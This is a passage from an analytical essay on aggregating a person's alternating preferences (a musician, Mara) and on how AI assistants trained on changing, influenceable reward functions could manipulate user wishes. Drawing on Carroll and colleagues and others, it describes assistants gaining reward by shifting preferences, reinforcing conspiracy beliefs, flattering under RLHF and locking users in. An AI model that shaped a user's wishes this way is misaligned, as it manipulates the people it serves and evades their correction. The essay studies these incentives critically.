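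Mara has capacity in both phases. In June she understands what she is giving up by teaching and can explain why she wants to teach. Applying the first exception in Article 2:1 to her by analogy would give the helper no ground for overriding her in any month. Her March instruction would have to be the kind of directive that Gergel and colleagues describe as the most controversial, one that applies whether or not the person has capacity. The respondent who values mania resembles Mara more than most of the others do, if that person does retain capacity while manic. High support for directives among people who expect to lose capacity is therefore poor evidence that instructions Mara gives in one phase may bind her in the other.

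### A waiting period

The helper could take a milder approach and act on a request only after Mara has maintained it for n months. If she changes her mind before then, the request lapses. She could agree to this rule in both phases, because it applies equally to both. Legal delays serve a similar purpose, such as the requirement that a legislature read a bill twice. Schelling observed that a delay mainly stops a self that stays in control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the delay.

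Both of Mara's phases can outlast a short delay. Suppose that her reversals are time-driven, that moving costs nothing (c = 0), and that she makes each request as soon as her preference swings. If n is less than 3, she spends the first n months of every phase in the life she has just stopped wanting:

- performing phase: −3n + 3(4 − n) = 12 − 6n
- teaching phase: −2n + 2(3 − n) = 6 − 4n
- full cycle: 18 − 10n

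Performing throughout gives her 6 per cycle, so any wait longer than 1.2 months but shorter than 3 is worse than never moving her from the stage.

| Wait in months | What the helper does | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moves her at every swing | 18 |
| 1 | Moves her one month after every swing | 8 |
| 2 | Moves her two months after every swing | −2 |
| 2.9 | Moves her shortly before a teaching phase ends | −11 |
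| 3 up to 4 | Keeps her on stage once she is there | 6 |
| 4 or more | Leaves her wherever she starts | 6 on stage, −6 in the classroom |

A two-month wait is worse than either complying at once or refusing, though it may look like a sensible compromise. The helper still moves her twice per cycle, but too late for her to benefit much.

The result changes abruptly when the wait reaches 3 months. Mara's request to teach now always lapses before the helper acts on it, while a request to perform can still succeed, because she maintains it for 4 months. If she starts in the classroom, she moves to the stage once and stays there. With a wait of 4 months, neither request lasts long enough for the helper to act. A rule that seemed to treat her phases equally thus locks her into performing when the wait is 3 months and prevents any move when it is 4. In the even case, the total is 6 − 4n for waits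 under 3 months, and any longer wait leaves her wherever she starts.

The waiting period works better against wishes that are much shorter than Mara's phases. A wait of about a week (n = 0.25) lowers her total by only 2.5 per cycle and blocks a two-day urge to sell the instrument. Selling it would lower her total by 24 in every later cycle. The helper can avoid the 2.5 loss by requiring a wait only for irreversible acts. That wait should be at least 3 months, so that no single teaching phase can outlast it. If Mara has given up performing for good, she can still sell the instrument three months later.

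Delays do less harm if her reversals are choice-driven. Her request then never lapses, and each new phase lasts its full length because it begins only when she gets the life she asked for. With a wait of n months, one round takes 7 + 2n months and gives her 18 − 5n. If the wait is two months, she gets 8 over 11 months, compared with −2 over 7 months when the reversals are time-driven. No fixed wait, however long, will keep her in one life, so a helper who used the delay for that purpose would only make her wait repeatedly.

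When the passage of time causes the reversals, making each request early removes the loss, as it does with a notice period. With a two-month wait, Mara would ask for a teaching post two months into her tour and ask to return to the stage one month into her teaching phase. This works only if she is willing in each phase to prepare for what she will want in the next, and someone who wants to bind her later self is not willing to do that.

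## AI assistants that learn from the swings and can change them

The helpers considered so far respond to Mara's swings without trying to prevent them. An AI assistant that talks with her every day and chooses which offers she sees may also affect what she wants. If its training rewards it for satisfying her wishes, it can earn more reward by shifting her wishes toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

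### A model of changing evaluations

Developers usually train an AI system to maximize the total of a single reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that this function stays the same. Their dynamic-reward model has three elements at each step:

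- the state s, which covers facts outside the person, such as whether Mara has a teaching post
- the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens
- the assistant's action a.

Together, these determine how likely each next state and next cognitive state is, so one action can change both Mara's job and what she thinks of it. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone in cognitive state θ gives to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. That person doesn't have to be in θ when the step happens, so the model can represent what Mara in March thinks of a December in the classroom.

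Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. This is the familiar conflict between a self-binding directive and a later wish. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

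The researchers call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Before he believes in them, he values each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he does, he values each exposure at 100. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30.

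Most people would object to converting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose case has exactly the same numbers. When she is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but once she has energy, she wants the nudges. Many people would find the trainer's influence acceptable, or at least less objectionable. So the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether an influence is legitimate. Mara's strengths of 3 and 2 likewise aren't enough to tell whether an assistant that ended her swings would be helping her settle down or manipulating her.

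### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an assistant when a person's evaluations change. They find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the assistant may do nothing useful. The results below extend their work to Mara, who is not one of their examples and whose numbers are invented.

Suppose Mara's swings are time-driven unless the assistant interferes, that it can keep her in either phase without penalty, and that c is 3. She starts on stage at the beginning of a performing phase. The last column scores each month by what she actually wants that month.

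| Objective | Which wish judges each month | What the assistant does | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her wish in that month | Keeps her on stage and keeps her wanting it | 21 |
| Final reward | Her wish at the end | Keeps her on stage and makes sure she wants it at the end | 6 until the end is near |
| Initial reward | Her wish when the system learned it | Keeps her in the life she then wanted | 6 on stage, −6 in the classroom |
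| Natural shifts reward | The wish she would have had that month if the assistant did nothing | Moves her at every swing | 12 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her wish in that month, provided the assistant does not alter her wishes | Moves her at every swing | 12 |
| Myopic reward | Her current wish, looking one month ahead | Moves her at every swing | 12 |
| Privileged reward | A wish that someone has picked as the correct one | Keeps her in that life | 6 on stage, −6 in the classroom |
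| ParetoUD | Every wish she could have, each of which must accept the result | Leaves her on stage | 6 |

Under initial reward, the assistant gains nothing directly by changing how Mara will judge it later. But if it learns her wishes in March, it will treat June in the classroom as a loss however much she then wants to teach, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Mara could dismiss the assistant in June and find a post herself, the assistant would also gain by preventing the swing. Retraining it on fresh answers every seven months wouldn't help, because she would always be in the same phase when she answered.

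An assistant that follows initial reward can even change a person's wishes for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will dislike being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write and then keeps him writing, though he then values each further step at −10.

Under final reward, the result depends on when the assistant's planning period ends. A period of 60 months ends in a performing phase, so she should spend all five years on stage. A period of 62 months ends in a teaching phase, so she should spend all of it in the classroom if the assistant can't influence her. An assistant that can influence her would score higher under this rule by keeping her on stage and making her prefer performing just before the end. That scores 62 × 3 = 186, compared with 62 × 2 = 124 for the classroom.

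Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people compare a language model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Since people judge after reading, the model can gain by flattering them or hiding information. The resemblance is loose, though, because a model has much less opportunity to change someone with a single answer than over years of conversation.

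### The reward for ending the swings

Real-time reward gives the assistant the strongest reason to interfere with Mara's alternation. If it follows her, it scores 18 − 2c per cycle. If it keeps her wanting the stage, it scores 7 × 3 = 21, because she is in the life she wants every month and never moves, so it gains 3 + 2c by ending the swings. In the even case the gain is 2c, so the assistant has a reason to end the swings whenever moving lowers its score.

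Even if the assistant could hold only the teaching wish in place, it would score 14 with Mara in the classroom, more than the 12 from following her when c is 3. Lengthening each performing phase by a month and shortening each teaching phase by a month would also raise the total, from 18 − 2c to 19 − 2c. Mara might easily think so small a change was her own. The assistant could also gain without altering the phases, by making her want each life more intensely while she has it.

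The assistant wouldn't necessarily have to deceive her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and that they are more likely to persist with something they have already invested in. An assistant could use both effects by booking Mara's next tour early and reminding her how much she has put into it. Neither effect is sure to work on someone who has left the stage many times.

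Mara's score of 21 is a now-for-now sum, so it includes her wish to teach only in the months when she has it. If the assistant prevents that wish from returning, the score includes no penalty for doing so. This weakens the argument, which a defender of real-time reward could make, that the score shows Mara is better off because she has what she wants every month and nobody has to lose a teacher in mid-term. She also won't have a later teaching phase in which to complain, as she would if she had been kept on stage against her will.

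Carroll and colleagues point out that this defence also depends on adding values over time and comparing strengths between different selves, both of which philosophers dispute. If Bob could protect himself by rating conversion as worse the longer it would last, Bob the believer should be able to raise his own numbers in reply, and so on without end. Similarly, Mara could give the loss of her teaching phases a large enough negative value in June to stop the assistant, then cancel it out in August.

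The assistant's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose ending the swings takes months of pressure, which lowers Mara's total reward by 50. At c = 3, the assistant gains 9 per cycle afterwards, so it makes up the 50 after about 39 months. An assistant that plans five years ahead would therefore apply the pressure, while one that plans one year ahead would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for two reward functions, that if influence raises the long-run average reward, it is optimal under real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon. Their theorem assumes that the person can't return to the first reward function, so it doesn't cover Mara's natural swings, although the arithmetic is similar.

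A short horizon isn't always safer. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which attracts a reader today but makes her distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps recommending it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. An assistant that looks only one month ahead might book Mara the most exciting concert every month and exhaust her by the third. Like a helper under the present-phase rule, it would also miss some worthwhile moves, because it weighs c against the gain from a single month.

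### What forbidding influence would allow

Carroll and colleagues count an assistant as influencing a person if the person's evaluations develop at all differently than they would have if the assistant had always done nothing. Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant must not influence the person but may otherwise do whatever scores best month by month. If Mara's swings are time-driven, this amounts to the sum rule, so the threshold for c is again 6.

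The objective works badly if her reversals are choice-driven. If the assistant does nothing, Mara stays on stage and, from the fourth month on, always wants to teach. If it finds her a teaching post, she will want the stage again, which would not have happened otherwise. Giving her a full teaching phase therefore counts as influence, and the constraint forbids it.

Natural shifts reward leads to a different mistake. It scores every month by the wish she would have had if she had stayed on stage, which after the fourth month is always the wish to teach. The assistant moves her to the classroom, but when she asks to leave three months later, it keeps her there at −3 a month.

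A different baseline could avoid both results. Without an assistant, Mara would probably apply for posts herself and alternate anyway, so helping her move would not change how her wishes develop. But someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is hard in practice. In the clickbait case they treat serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. An assistant that shows Mara job offers has no obviously neutral order in which to list them.

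A ban on influence also rules out help that Mara might want. Tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people, and Carroll and colleagues don't want to exclude AI systems that do the same. If Mara asked in both phases for help settling on one life, an assistant under this ban would have to refuse.

ParetoUD was designed to allow influence of this kind. The assistant's behaviour must score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the assistant chooses one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. In effect this is a unanimity rule for Mara's phases, so it blocks any move between her two lives. The assistant can still negotiate better pay or insure her instrument.

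If Mara's wishes were persistence-conditional, applying only while she still held them, she would have no reason in either phase to block what she wants in the other phase's months. In the model, however, a reward function depends on the external state and the action, not on what the person wants at the time. To make her wishes conditional in this way, a developer would have to record the phase, or the month that predicts it, as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate changes in their own evaluations.

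### A change of mind or a wrong answer

An assistant has to learn Mara's wishes from what she says and does. The model's cognitive states include passing moods and false beliefs, because current methods for learning rewards don't separate these from preferences. When Mara reverses an answer, she may be entering a new phase, or she may just be tired.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people reverse their answers to moral questions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. There were five sessions over up to two weeks, and 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at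 least three of them.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They changed it more often when the choice was difficult for them and when they took more of the patients' features into account. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

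Their measure of stability is the share of answers that match the person's more common answer. It ignores order, so it can't identify alternation. Suppose Mara answers the same question twice in each of three sessions. If she says stage, stage, classroom, classroom, stage, stage, her stability is four-sixths, the same as if she says stage, classroom, stage, stage, classroom, stage. The first record looks like phases, because she agrees with herself within each session and changes between sessions. The second looks more like noise. Asking twice on the same day is therefore useful to a helper, as long as Mara doesn't just repeat her first answer from memory.

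Even an orderly change can be hard to interpret. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons. When AI systems learned from the answers, one method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Errors for that least stable group also generally increased with the number of questions since training.

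The participants were mostly choosing for strangers in an imaginary hospital, so the 6% to 20% may not apply to people's wishes about their own careers, but it does suggest how noise could affect a helper. Suppose Mara answers a weekly question about which life she wants, 10% of her answers are wrong at random, and c is 3. A helper who acts on every answer moves her about 6.7 times per cycle instead of twice, and her total falls from 12 to about −6. If the helper waits for two matching answers in a row, her total is about 7. That is only slightly more than the 6 she would get by staying on stage, partly because the helper notices each real swing later.

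### Relearning after every swing

Some systems adapt faster when a real change occurs. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses how to choose which language model's answer to show a user when the system gets feedback only on the answer it chose. A system that has become confident about a user's tastes stops trying alternatives, so it can keep making the same mistake after her tastes change. Their method tracks its prediction errors for each user. After an unusually large error, it lowers its confidence about the features involved but not about the rest. If a user starts to want longer answers, for example, it doesn't have to relearn that she wants accurate ones.

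They tested the method on data from 1,500 users and 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. After moderate changes, it scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always picked the answer it currently rated best. The two did about equally well when preferences stayed the same. Systems that stopped learning did worse than random choice.

For someone like Mara, the cost of relearning comes back with every swing. The authors bound the total loss by a term for stable periods plus

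S × O(Δ × δ),

where S is the number of shifts, Δ is the length of the recovery period after each one, δ is the largest prediction error after a shift, and O means "up to a constant factor". Over ten years Mara has 34 swings. If the assistant needed half a month to recover from each, she would lose 5 per cycle, the same as with a half-month waiting period. The algorithm has no step for storing an old preference in case it returns. An assistant that remembered both of Mara's phases would only have to work out which one she was in. It would also need less evidence, which matters because Mara gets far fewer job offers than a chatbot user gets answers.

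Training can also produce reversals. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study a language model that developers retrain repeatedly on comparisons between its own answers. In each round the model shifts towards the answers people prefer, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. If people's preferences among three answers form a circle, like the majorities among Mara's three lives, the model may keep shifting from one answer to the next and never settle.

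Suppose that each answer beats the next in the circle with probability ½ + a. An even mix of the three answers is then an unstable resting point if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1,

where α measures how closely the reference model follows the latest version, β how strongly each round changes the model, and λ the share of comparisons that come from the latest version's own answers. For example, if a is 0.3, α is 0.5 and λ is 1, the model oscillates when β is above 5. If only half of the comparisons come from its own answers, it takes a β above 10. Chen and colleagues also found oscillation in simulations with ratings of real answers. To get circles, however, they compared different pairs by different criteria, such as one pair by helpfulness and another by clarity, so the results don't show how often one person's preferences are circular.

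These circles occur among answers given at a single time, and they need at least three options. An assistant trained this way might advise Mara to perform, then to compose, then to teach, while the pattern in her own answers stayed the same. With only two options, Chen and colleagues' results suggest lock-in instead. If the reference model always follows the latest version, each round of training amplifies even a small, steady majority until the model gives only the preferred answer. Pooled over full cycles, four-sevenths of Mara's answers favour the stage, and repeated training could turn that majority into advice never to leave the stage.

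Mara might try to correct the assistant through her behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open something but stay on it impulsively. The platform tries to keep them there as long as possible. If tempting content holds a user for 20 minutes and content she values more holds her for 5, the platform gains by offering the valued content only if she opens the tempting content less than a quarter of the time. She gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

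Shirali shows that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the platform's aim. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to look. In the model, a user's interests stay fixed during a session but can change between sessions, as when someone wants calm music at work and a favourite singer in the evening. If Mara's interests changed before she benefited from her effort, she would have trained the assistant for a phase that was already over. The extra click wouldn't resolve her conflict either. It helps a deliberate wish prevail over an impulse, but she would be willing to click in both phases.

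### Assistants with memory

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations needs some way to handle contradictory entries, and its method can amount to an aggregation rule even if nobody intended one. If a new preference replaces the old one, the assistant follows Mara's current wish. If it keeps every statement and acts on the most frequent preference, the phase when Mara talks to it more counts for more. If it writes "prefers performing" in her profile after the first conversation and rarely revises this, the result is lock-in. A developer could tell users which of these happens and let them mark an entry as true only for the current phase.

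None of these studies tested a deployed assistant on a real person whose wish reversed and later returned. Carroll and colleagues derived the incentive to influence people from a formal model, and Shirali's result is also theoretical. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated the preference changes, while Keswani and colleagues asked real people to judge hypothetical patients. Even if an assistant's objective would reward it for lengthening or ending someone's phases, the assistant might not do so.

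A simple test could give an assistant two dated instructions from the same user, one to keep her on stage and one to keep her in the classroom, and then present a job offer. Reversing the dates would show whether the assistant follows the later instruction. Repeating the pair several times would show whether it recognizes a pattern and asks her about it. Testing whether the assistant influences the swings would take much longer, because researchers would have to compare how long people's phases last with and without it, and ask them in both phases whether they want the alternation to end. Satisfaction ratings alone would not be enough, because if the assistant had stopped Mara from wanting to teach, she would report being satisfied every month.
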